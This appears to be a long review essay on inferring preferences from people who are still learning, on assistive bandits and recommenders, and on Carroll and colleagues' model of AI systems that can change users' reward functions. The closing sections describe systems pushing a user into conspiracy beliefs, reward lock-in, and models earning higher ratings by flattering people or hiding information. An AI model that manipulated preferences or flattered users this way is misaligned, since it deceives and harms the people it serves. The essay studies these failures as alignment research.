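Suppose our driver cares about minutes saved and minutes of river view, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. She has one setting for how strongly she leans towards the motorway and another for the embankment. Raising the motorway setting by a small unit saves 3 minutes and loses 1 minute of view. Raising the embankment setting by the same unit saves 1 minute and adds 2 minutes of view. Her learning rate is 0.1, and the observer sees the motorway setting rise by 0.1 and the embankment setting by 0.5. Dividing each change by the learning rate gives 3θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, so θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, which means she values a minute of river view twice as much as a minute saved.

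If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, doubling it and halving both weights fits the changes equally well, so the observer can infer only the ratio of the weights. If two features always rise and fall together, the observer can't infer their separate weights from any number of steps.

When Ramponi and colleagues have only recordings, they estimate the settings from behaviour, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the weights. One part of their error bound shrinks with more learning steps. The other part shrinks only with more data on each policy, though it did not visibly worsen the results in their experiments. In a grid with five kinds of square, their method recovered the weights of four learners, including Q-learning and soft policy improvement. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps on two of the others.

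The regression also succeeded on the hopping robot, where it only had to estimate weights for two features, the distance moved and the effort used. The older method had to fit a neural network, so some of the regression's advantage probably came from the researchers' choice of features.

### When every episode has a new policy

Both methods receive their recordings in batches, each from a single policy. Someone who learns after every drive never provides such a batch. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this by assuming that she learns slowly. Consecutive drives then come from nearly the same policy, so the observer can group them and fit one policy to each group.

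The learner follows REINFORCE, a simple gradient rule. After each action, she shifts her policy towards repeating it, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed. The observer compares the policies from successive bundles and trains a neural network to find the rewards that would explain the shifts. The observer therefore doesn't need to choose features beforehand.

A bigger bundle has more data but mixes more policies. The researchers prove an error bound that reflects this trade-off, but it guarantees little at the settings they use. With γ = 0.999 and 15 episodes per bundle, one term in the bound is about 56,000 times the largest difference between neighbouring policies, so the bound is useful only if that difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below about 0.00002.

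In the experiment, the learner crossed a 7-by-7 grid to a goal with a reward of 20, over squares with penalties of 2 to 5, for 5,000 episodes of 15 steps. A program trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the learner's final policy at 57.5. The outline of the reward was visible after 750 episodes. Estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited, and the program's average score could fall to 46.9 if the observer guessed the size of her policy network poorly. The observer also had to know the learning rate and see every state and action.

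### Work from 2025 and 2026

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend both of their bandit results to tasks with many steps. If an observer copies a low-regret learner's last action in each state, its total regret exceeds hers by at most the number of states. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with improving estimates, the observer can again recover the sizes of her preferences, but it learns little about states she seldom enters. The researchers leave open whether an observer can predict such a learner's full choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

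Others assume the observer sees more than behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes an observer that sees a learner's successive settings and noisy gradients, and can track a reward that changes over time. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to estimate the gradient at points the learner never visited and use those estimates to reconstruct the whole function she is optimising. This assumption may suit a radar system that adjusts itself automatically, one of Krishnamurthy's main examples, but an observer can't see a person's gradients.

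In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) infer the payoff rule of a game, such as a system of road tolls, from the moves of several players who are learning to play. Many payoff rules can lead to the same settled play, so An and Du use the moves made before play settles. Their players learn from the payoff that every alternative move would have given them, whereas a diner has less information about the dishes she didn't order.

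An observer can also use imperfect behaviour without modelling how it changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that adding less capable demonstrators to an expert can greatly narrow the set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes the expert, given a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. An observer might treat the stages of one person's learning as several demonstrators, but would need to know how far she fell short at each stage.

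| Method | How the learner changes | What the observer needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | A batch of behaviour from each policy, γ, a rough α | Reward up to shaping |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Steps along the gradient | A batch from each policy, γ, the reward's features | Feature weights, or their ratios |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Small REINFORCE steps | All states and actions, the learning rate, γ | A reward for each state, after rescaling |
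| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Boltzmann choices, with estimates that approach the truth | All states and actions, β | Differences in Q where she goes often |
| Krishnamurthy and Snow | Noisy gradient steps with random restarts | Her settings and gradients | The whole function she is optimising |

### What a change in behaviour gives away

An expert's gradient is zero, because no small change to the policy would improve it. In the regression, the equation becomes 0 = G θ, which θ = 0 always satisfies, so the observer can't rule out that the expert cares about nothing. The observer can rule that out for a learner whose policy is still changing, and the size and direction of each change give more information about what she wants. She also goes to places that an expert avoids. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a racing driver on a new circuit, whose early laps include dangerous situations,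 so an observer can see what she tries to get out of.

Giles and Chan measured when this makes a learner the better source. They simulated learners and people who already knew the reward, gave an observer the right model of each, and calculated how much each group's behaviour reduced the observer's uncertainty.

The effect is simplest in their apple-and-banana world, in the version where the person gets the wrong fruit with probability ε. Suppose the apple is on the left and the banana on the right, and the observer sees both which side she reaches for and which fruit she gets. The observer then has more information than the restaurant's till recorded, because each hypothesis about her tastes now implies how much she enjoyed the fruit she got.

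Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 1, and the person reaches twice. A learner's first reach is random. Say she reaches left, gets a banana, and takes that one experience as her estimate of what reaching left is worth. She then reaches left again with probability 73% if she prefers bananas and 27% if she prefers apples. The second reach therefore gives the observer about 0.16 bits of information, out of the one bit needed to know which fruit she prefers. This amount is the same for every ε, because the information comes from how she reacts to the fruit she got.

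Someone who knows their tastes and the value of ε gives about 0.69 bits of information over two reaches when ε is 0. As ε rises, this person has less reason to prefer either direction, and the learner becomes the more informative of the two at about ε = 0.32. At ε = 0.5, the knowledgeable person reveals nothing, while the learner gives 0.16 bits.

At that point, however, she is learning something false. She reaches left again because she got a banana that way, although the direction makes no difference, and this mistake reveals what she likes. A better learner would realise that her reach didn't matter and stop reacting to what she got, so her choices would reveal as little about her preferences as the expert's do.

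Giles and Chan also built a four-state environment in which an expert behaves identically under any of four rewards related by shaping. Someone who observes only the expert can therefore never have more than a one-in-four chance of identifying the true reward. With β at 5, an observer of the learner became practically certain of the true reward within 500 episodes.

This is consistent with Jacq and colleagues' proof that shaping has no effect on soft policy improvement. Their learner evaluates every action in a state, so the shaping bonus raises all of them equally and cancels out. The learner in the four-state environment starts with every estimate at zero and updates only the estimates for actions she has tried. A bonus therefore makes those actions look better than the untried ones, which changes her behaviour. The observer must know her starting estimates to get the extra information.

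A more natural test used a slippery 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square could have one of five values from 0 to 4, which gives 25 hypotheses. The learner could be more informative than the expert when choices were fairly random (β = 2), but the expert was more informative when choices were less random (β = 10).

In randomly generated environments with three to six states, a single episode from the expert was usually more informative than one from the learner, but the learner's episodes were more informative in total. Giles and Chan explain that the expert keeps answering the same very informative question, about the best way to behave, while the learner answers many smaller ones about whatever has just happened to her. One type of learner was especially informative near the start, when few past experiences could have caused any change in her behaviour.

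The expert is therefore the better source when choices are precise, actions have reliable effects, and the record is short, as with the five bandit choices that Chan and colleagues simulated. An observer can also make good use of an expert without knowing how that person learns. These comparisons leave out this practical advantage because they give the observer the correct learning rule.

### How far these learners resemble people

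All of these experiments used simulated learners. Ramponi and colleagues cite some evidence that people learn in a way similar to gradient methods, and studies of movement give partial support. *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, Lao and colleagues, 2019) found that when people adjust the aim of their hand, the steepness of the reward around their current aim affects how they learn. But *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* reports that simulated gradient learners tended towards extreme movements, and that a form of Q-learning better explained how people behaved.

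Choices between separate options fit less well. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, psychologist Anne Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, who learned by trial and error which of three actions was right for each of several images. People avoided repeating their mistakes when there were two or three images, but in most of the datasets they had largely stopped doing so when there were six. The best explanation combined a short-lived memory of what had worked with a habit that strengthened whatever the person chose, right or wrong. Neither part is a standard reinforcement learning rule, but together they learn well.

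*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* also found that people favour the actions they have chosen most often, even when another is just as good. This is a problem for methods that treat every increase in an action's probability as a sign of reward. If our driver takes the tunnel more often each week out of habit, we will infer from the regression that she likes something about it.

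People also produce data slowly. A driver who makes two commutes per working day would take about a year and a half to produce the 750 episodes after which the outline of the reward first became visible, and about ten years to produce the full 5,000. The driver's tastes would have to stay fixed throughout.

A learner who fits the model perfectly may still have known what she wanted from the start, like the chess beginner. In soft policy improvement, the learner evaluates her current policy correctly but hasn't finished improving it, and the formula is the same whether she evaluated it by tasting, exploring or thinking. Giles and Chan note that their learners know neither what they want nor how the environment works, so their estimates of Q reflect both kinds of ignorance.

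This is convenient for recovering a fixed reward, since the observer needn't know what the person was ignorant of. An assistant has more need to know. If our driver stops driving along the embankment after a week, she may have discovered that it fills with traffic at six o'clock, or that river views bore her. A traffic report would have saved her the week in the first case, but in the second she may have had to drive the route to find out.

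## Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

An observer has to wait for the driver to try the embankment, but an assistant can send her along it. This could help, because people often stop trying things too early, as about a third of Delaney and colleagues' fruit buyers did. By sending her there, the assistant also partly decides what she learns about herself, and therefore what anyone can infer from her later choices.

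Chan and colleagues model this situation as the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms she has had so far and how much she enjoyed them.
2. The assistant sees her request and picks an arm, which may be a different one.
3. She experiences the reward of the arm the assistant picked. The assistant doesn't see the reward.

Suppose our newcomer lets an app book her lunches. She asks for the Thai place, the app books a table there or somewhere else, and she eats. The app records what she asked for and where it sent her, but not whether she enjoyed the food. Its goal is to keep her regret low, and its only evidence of how she is getting on is her next request.

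The app can always do as well as she would alone by granting every request. It can't beat the best possible bandit player, who observes every reward and makes perfect use of it, because it never has more information about the rewards than she does.

### Copying the most frequent request

Someone who already knows what they like is easy to help. The assistant can simply pick whatever the person has asked for most often so far. Let f_i be the share of requests that go to arm *i*, f_* the share that goes to the best arm, and Δ_i the gap between their average rewards. If the person asks for the best arm most often, and each request is independent of the others, Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret, over any number of rounds, is at most

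Σ_i Δ_i / (√f_* − √f_i)².

The assistant makes a mistake only when a worse arm has the most requests. After *t* requests, the probability that a worse arm *i* has the most is at most exp(−t(√f_* − √f_i)²), which shrinks fast enough that its sum over all future rounds is finite.

Suppose the colleague who has eaten in the neighbourhood for ten years asks for the three places, worth 8, 6 and 5 points, 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. On his own, he loses an average of 0.7 points a day to slips and whims. With the assistant, he loses at most about 24 points over his whole career, so he is better off by the 35th lunch at the latest. No assistant can guarantee such a fixed limit on losses for someone who is still learning, because even the best bandit player's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time.

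The same assistant can do badly for the restaurant customer who tried the new dish once, didn't like it and went back to the old one, which pleases her half the time. By the third meal she has asked for the old dish more often than the new one, so the assistant will serve it from then on. There is a three-in-four chance that the old dish is the right one for her. If it isn't, the new dish would please her at one more meal in every six, on average. She therefore loses an expected 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of a good meal per visit, or one good meal in every 24, for as long as she eats there. Chan and colleagues prove that copying can trap a greedy learner in this way, so that the pair's regret grows in proportion to time.

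A strictly greedy customer would have got stuck even without the assistant. Copying does more harm to a customer who orders the new dish 5% of the time. On her own, she might find out that she likes it, but the assistant treats these orders as mistakes and brings her the old dish, which removes her only way of exploring.

### Serving something she didn't ask for

A better assistant sometimes overrules the person. Chan and colleagues prove that if she asks most often for the arm that has given her the best average reward so far, some assistant can bring the average regret per round down to zero in the long run. This holds even if she makes mistakes and never explores.

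Their assistant runs trials on a timetable. For example, the app could choose for the newcomer on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, going through the places in turn. She would keep revisiting every place, but trials would make up a shrinking share of her lunches, with 31 in the first 1,000 and 100 in the first 10,000. On all other days the app books the place she has requested most. Her averages approach the true values, and the best place eventually becomes her most frequent request.

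The guarantee requires little of the person, but it is also weak because it doesn't limit how long this takes. Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how many meals she has left. Suppose the assistant serves the restaurant customer the new dish once more and grants all her requests after that. She has a one-in-three chance of liking it, compared with one in two for the old dish, so the imposed meal loses her 1/6 of a success on average. If she does like it, her estimate for the new dish rises to 1/2 and she asks for it again. If she likes it that time too, her estimate rises to 3/5, and she gains at least 1/10 of a success per meal from then on. The expected gain is therefore at least 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/60 per meal, which makes up for the lost 1/6 within ten more meals. The assistant should overrule her once if she is going to eat there more than a dozen times, but not if she has only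 a few meals left.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift abandons the best restaurant in town after one disappointing meal, however many good ones she has had there, so her regret grows in proportion to time. Yet Chan and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 1 or 0, an assistant can help her do as well as the best possible bandit player.

Her requests still reveal whether she liked the last place the app sent her to, because she asks for it again only if she did. The app can therefore treat her requests as reports of what she liked, run the best known bandit strategy on those reports, and send her wherever that strategy selects, even if she asked for somewhere else.

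She would be just as easy to help if she asked for one fixed restaurant after every good meal and another after every bad one. Her requests would then serve as ratings, and it would be simpler to give her a rating button to press. But few people use such buttons, as Yao, Li and colleagues observe of recommender systems.

How much a person's requests reveal sets a limit on how well any assistant can do. Suppose that each of *N* arms is equally likely to be the best, and the assistant wants its chance of picking a worse one to be at most *f*. Chan and colleagues show that her requests up to that point must then carry at least

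(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 restaurants and a 10% chance of error, that is 2.6 bits out of the 4 needed to name the best one for certain. (With two restaurants the bound is below zero and so rules nothing out.) The result follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess from a given amount of information, so no cleverness on the assistant's side gets round it. Her requests also can't carry more information than her experiences have given her. An assistant that only ever picks its current best guess may therefore starve itself of information, because she never tries the places that would give her something to report.

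### Fifty rounds with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with the five learning rules from their earlier experiment, this time with four arms and 50 rounds. For each rule, they trained a neural network as the assistant, using 100 batches of 5,000 simulated people with randomly drawn tastes. The training program used the rewards to improve the network, but the network received only the requests and its own past picks. They averaged the results over 100,000 runs.

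The table shows how much total reward the simulated people gained or lost compared with having no assistant.

| Learning rule | Assistant models the learning rule | Assistant assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant with the right model helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, who was already playing almost perfectly. The learner using win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, with regret falling to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted rule. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. The learner using Thompson sampling gained little, although that rule works much better than win-stay-lose-shift without an assistant.

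An assistant that assumed noisy optimality was worse than no help for every learner except the one using the upper credible limit rule. That rule includes a lot of random noise, so an assistant that smooths out errors probably helps there even with the wrong model. The ε-greedy learner lost the most, which makes sense if the assistant was cancelling the random picks she explores with. Assistants that expected the wrong kind of learning had mixed results.

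The information bound was also a useful guide in practice. Across a range of learning rules, the more a person's first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who used less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling were easier to help.

In another version, the assistant decides at the start of each round whether to pick an arm itself or let the person choose. It learns about her preferences only from the rounds in which she chooses. The trained assistants learned to act in three phases. They first *explored*, giving her all the arms about equally so that she could form an opinion. They then *observed* which arms she chose, and finally *exploited* this information by picking her apparent favourite for the remaining rounds. An assistant trained for someone who already knows her tastes skipped the first phase.

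That tour makes sense only if today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their bandit has no states, so it can't represent someone getting tired of curry. An assistant that took that person's "not curry again" for dislike would be wrong. The bandit also can't represent choices that are hard to undo, such as a career, which a person can't sample as easily as a restaurant.

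### When she can refuse

In the assistive bandit, the person has to accept whatever the assistant picks, whereas a film service can only recommend. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one option at a time to a user who is still learning. She keeps a range of uncertainty around each option's average and refuses an option only if its whole range lies below another's. The system observes whether she accepts an option, but not how much she enjoys it.

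A person may refuse an option early on only because her first experience of it was unlucky, so the researchers' method doesn't rule out any options at that stage. It recommends one option until she refuses it, moves on to the next, and later returns to them all. Once she has accepted enough recommendations for her judgement to be reliable, the method keeps recommending whichever remaining option she has accepted least often. It now drops an option permanently the first time she refuses it, and continues until one is left.

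Being this patient takes many recommendations. For a user with standard settings and four options, Yao and colleagues' formula requires 160 acceptances in the first phase to keep the chance of error to 5%, and 1,600 to keep it to 0.5%. If the system could see her enjoyment, the same tenfold improvement would take less than twice as many recommendations. They prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth. They suggest treating each option as a category, such as thrillers, so that she can watch different films instead of the same one 400 times.

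A large catalogue adds another difficulty, because she can judge an item only if she has tried similar ones. If the first recommendations happen to favour thrillers, she learns mostly about thrillers, and her choices then lead the system to recommend more of them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, offer the user two items at a time and deliberately choose pairs that reveal more about her tastes. Their bound on the system's total regret after *T* rounds grows roughly as

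T^(1/2 + γ),

where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches 1/2 for one who barely learns at all. A hundred times as many rounds multiplies the bound by about 10 for the first user and by about 32 for one halfway between. Near γ = 1/2 it multiplies the bound by almost 100, so the average loss hardly shrinks. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, but the dependence on γ is a good reason to help the user learn faster instead of just waiting for her.

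Even when users have information the system lacks, their choices may stop revealing it. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) analyses a recommender whose advice is good but imperfect. Users find it sensible to follow the advice blindly, so their choices no longer show where it is wrong. The better the advice gets, the longer the recommender takes to improve it. The assistive bandit avoids this problem because the person makes her request before the assistant acts.

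### What happens with real people

Chan and colleagues' experiments used simulated people. A few months earlier, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping group of researchers, had tested a gentler kind of assistance with 52 online workers. The workers played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. They named the machine they wanted, saw which one a program would choose, and then made the final decision themselves. The programs had an easier task than Chan and colleagues' assistant because they could see the payoffs.

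Only one of the four programs improved on what people achieved alone, a version of upper confidence bound that explores less as the game nears its end. People playing alone had an average regret of 23 and the program alone had 22, but together they had less regret than either. The standard version of upper confidence bound did almost as well alone, but people paired with it had 6 points more regret than people paired with the modified version.

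The players changed their minds to agree with a suggestion only about once in 30 pulls, but the suggestions had a delayed effect. When people could see what the best program suggested, they tried it within two pulls on average. People playing alone took an average of 5.4 pulls to try the machine it would have suggested. An assistant that assumes people will follow its advice immediately would therefore misjudge the effect of that advice.

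People also seemed to do best with a program that explored as they did. Of the 21 players who tried everything first and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the program that did the same. Of the other 31, who kept exploring throughout, 16% did best with that program. The researchers sorted the players by hand, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the finding from simulations that no single assistant suits every learner.

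The slot machines paid points, so these players were learning about the machines rather than their own tastes. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation. In that study, a neural network was trained to predict how people learn to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot used these predictions to teach, it exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice and correct for it. Ten participants steered significantly better with this teaching than without it, although they didn't feel that they had improved or that they understood the robot better. People who don't notice an assistant's influence when it helps them may also miss it when it harms them.

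A language model can explore someone's preferences by showing them drafts. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models to help people whose wishes are still vague. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes, from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat", and can state only the ones she has discovered. She can't answer when asked what kind of pet she wants, but a poem about a cat makes her realise she wanted a cat. The model earns a point for each wish she discovers and loses up to a point for a reply that is too long.

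In simulations, this training generally helped users discover more of their wishes. The researchers then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for a model that had only been instructed to help people discover what they wanted. If the groups were equal in size, the trained and ordinary models differed by one person, so the study is weak evidence that the training made people more satisfied.

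### For and against exploring on her behalf

Exploring is most worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have stopped too soon. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, a six-week study of 1,859 users of the film site MovieLens. Some users saw an extra row of more varied recommendations, some got both the row and a slider to control the variety, and the rest saw the usual page.

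Users with narrow viewing histories came back more often when they had the slider, logging in 8.3 times on average against 5.7 for similar users with the usual page. They were still returning more often in the three months after the slider was removed. Users with varied histories saved fewer films to watch later when they had the slider, 0.69 per visit against 1.03 without it. We would expect this if exploring helps people who have done too little of it and wastes the time of people who have done plenty. But the researchers compared many measures, so chance may explain some of the differences, and logging in isn't the same as enjoying a film. A narrow history is also an unreliable sign of too little exploration, since the user may have tried many genres years ago and found that they prefer Westerns.

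Exploration requires a person to give up something now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary tests on recommendation platforms often find that exploring has no effect on engagement or reduces it. They argue that such tests miss the long-term benefits, which they attribute to growth in the range of content the platform can recommend. That may be good for users as a whole, but one person may sit through a dull video so that the platform can recommend better ones to somebody else. In the assistive bandit, the benefit goes to the same person who tried the option.

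One could also object that she asked for Thai food and should get it. Chan and colleagues' model can't account for this objection, because it counts only the rewards and assumes that a person whose requests are never granted will keep making them as before. A real customer might start asking for things strategically, or delete the app. It also matters how sure the assistant can be that she is making a mistake. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person steering a robot wants to put an object in a tray that is already full, and the robot nudges the person towards wanting to use the empty one. The researchers assume that "the robot knows best", which is reasonable when the question is which tray is full, but an assistant helping someone discover her tastes has no such knowledge.

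It can be hard to tell whether a person's attitude to risk is a mistake or a preference. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulate a person who gives losses more weight than gains and exaggerates small probabilities. Their assistant sees which kind of outcome she gets, but not how much she values it. It looks for values that would explain her choices given these biases, then uses those values to choose without the biases.

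In a game where the risky arm was better, the assistant raised her average return from 81.98 to 84.12, which wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.058) and was far below an unbiased player's 100.44. In a game where the safe arm was better, it lowered her return slightly, from 161.41 to 159.18, because her caution was already helping her. These effects are small, given that the assistant knew the exact size of each bias. If she simply dislikes gambling, her caution is part of what she wants, and an assistant that removes it is overriding her even when it raises her score.

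Offering her the trial instead of imposing it answers much of this objection. In *OtherTube* (2022), 36 of 41 people who browsed strangers' YouTube recommendations said they had found new interests. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, made the offer more specific. Their assistant told people what their feed mostly consisted of, offered a few directions they could click on, such as more travel or a surprise, and then gradually mixed in new posts. In a study of 28 people, those with this assistant looked at 7.4 categories in 15 minutes, against 4.1 for those with a chatbot that waited for them to speak first. Both groups felt about equally in control.

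The researchers have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the platform whose posts they used. They had also filled the feeds with only two or three categories beforehand, so people had an obvious reason to want a change. With 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss of control. Still, half of the people with the waiting chatbot didn't open it in the first five minutes, and some said they hadn't known what to say. An assistant that waits for instructions isn't much help to people in that position.

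An offer works less well as a safeguard when the person has no settled taste to check it against. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user can adopt only wishes she was already disposed to have, whereas a real person may build a wish out of whatever the model shows them. In 71 of their 75 conversations with real people, the person never reversed a preference. This could be because the drafts helped people find out what they wanted, or because people settled for the first specific idea the model showed them.

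## When the preferences themselves change

When a person forms a preference from what an assistant shows her, rather than discovering a taste she already had, the assistant has helped create the preference by which she will later judge the assistant. The assistive bandit can't represent this because its θ is fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues set out a model in which θ changes and the system's own actions can change it.

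### A decision process in which θ evolves

The *dynamic reward Markov decision process* extends the usual transition rule to cover the person's next reward parameters as well as the next state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The system now takes the action *a*, such as recommending a video. Each θ the person might come to have has its own reward function R_θ, which can be used to score any step, including steps from a time when she had a different θ. People make this kind of judgment whenever they regret something they enjoyed last year. The model does not specify which θ should be used for scoring.

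In the main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Conspiracy-minded Bob scores the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100. Each version of Bob judges the other's situation by his own standards, so natural Bob wouldn't want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

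A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy under natural Bob's reward function never shows the content, while the best policy under conspiracy-minded Bob's always shows it. Better inference wouldn't resolve this, since in this model the system already has both reward functions and an exact description of how its actions move Bob between them.

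Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with Bob's original self but with Diana's changed self. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the states, scores and transitions can give both answers.

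### Which θ should do the scoring?

The obvious candidates are the person's θ at the start (*initial reward*), at each moment (*real-time reward*) and at the end (*final reward*). Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The totals are:

| What the system does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, three times | 30 | 30 | 30 |
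| Shows conspiracy content, three times | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Initial reward protects Bob here. Developers use something close to it when they learn a reward function once and train a system to maximise it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they learn the function, the policy that maximises it is to keep showing him the content. If he later returned to his natural state, the system would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning the reward again every year may not end it, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist each time the developers asked.

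Maximizing initial reward can also destroy the preferences used to define it. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant should get him writing and keep him at it if the standard is his original ambition. He would then score his life at −10 per step, but initial reward does not include that score.

Real-time reward counts how the person feels about each step as it happens. If the system acts only twice, showing Bob the content gives a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing gives 20, so the system does nothing. With three or more steps, showing him the content gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple processes in which a person can change once, irreversibly, from one θ to another. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average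 without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks over time come close to maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could say that natural Bob should have named a larger penalty if he was so opposed to the change. But conspiracy-minded Bob could then name a larger reward, and natural Bob a larger penalty again. Adding their scores makes sense only if both use the same scale, which is the problem Houlding and Pettigrew had to deal with.

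Maximising the sum can even override a preference that never changes. Suppose a person scores doing nothing at 5 and an intervention at 0. After an intervention, she scores them at 25 and 20. She always prefers that the system do nothing, which would total 15 over three steps. But an intervention raises all her later scores, so intervening twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, and a system that maximises real-time reward intervenes.

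Final reward is the worst of the three for Bob. Even with a single step, showing the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because seeing the content changes Bob into someone who approves of it. Training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, and a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of the years of writing he hated.

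Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives, several of which depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. They define influence as any difference between how θ evolves with the system and how it would have evolved if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by the θ the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that θ, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
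| Constrained real-time | Maximises real-time reward without influencing θ | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | Looks only at the current step | Still allows harmful influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and rules out planning |
| Privileged | Scores every step by one chosen θ | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable θ scores at least as high as doing nothing, then picks one that no other allowed policy beats for one θ without losing for another | Often allows only doing nothing |

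ParetoUD works well when every version of a person agrees about what is bad. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each person Taylor might become would favour their own career, but both would agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's and Diana's cases the system can only do nothing, which protects Bob but means that Diana never gets a nudge. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a news feed, since any order of stories affects what people read.

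Myopia is also harder to achieve than it seems. A recommender may choose one video at a time, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. If its engineers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system that plans ahead.

### Learning and persuasion in the same model

In this model, θ stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything in her mind that affects how she scores an action, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Carroll and colleagues define it this way because existing methods of inferring rewards capture all of these together. As a result, a person who learns she dislikes a dish can look the same as one who has been talked out of liking it.

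Suppose our newcomer has never eaten fish curry. She thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, so she scores an order at 2. She tries it, dislikes it, and now scores it at −6. Suppose instead that she has eaten the curry for months and it is worth 2 to her. The app then shows her so many hostile reviews that she can no longer enjoy it, and its value to her falls to −6. In both cases, the model has one reward function that scores the order at 2 and a later one that scores it at −6. It doesn't include the reason for the change, which leaves open whether her choices could reveal it.

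A modeller can separate the cases by splitting the cognitive state into her tastes, θ, and her belief about them, b(θ). In the first case, only the belief changes. The curry was worth −6 to her all along, so a single reward function can score every step and there is no normative ambiguity. Her earlier self would also accept the new score, because she would have said beforehand that the app should stop ordering the curry if she turned out not to like it. In the second case, θ itself changes, and her earlier self might well object to what the app did.

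Even with the split, the modeller has to make a value judgement in choosing to score the app by the user's true tastes instead of her beliefs about them. Otherwise, the app could score well by convincing her that she loves a dish she would be happier without.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the changing θ as part of the state, and writing one reward function that depends on it, either amounts to real-time reward, with all its problems, or leaves open which θ to use to score each step.

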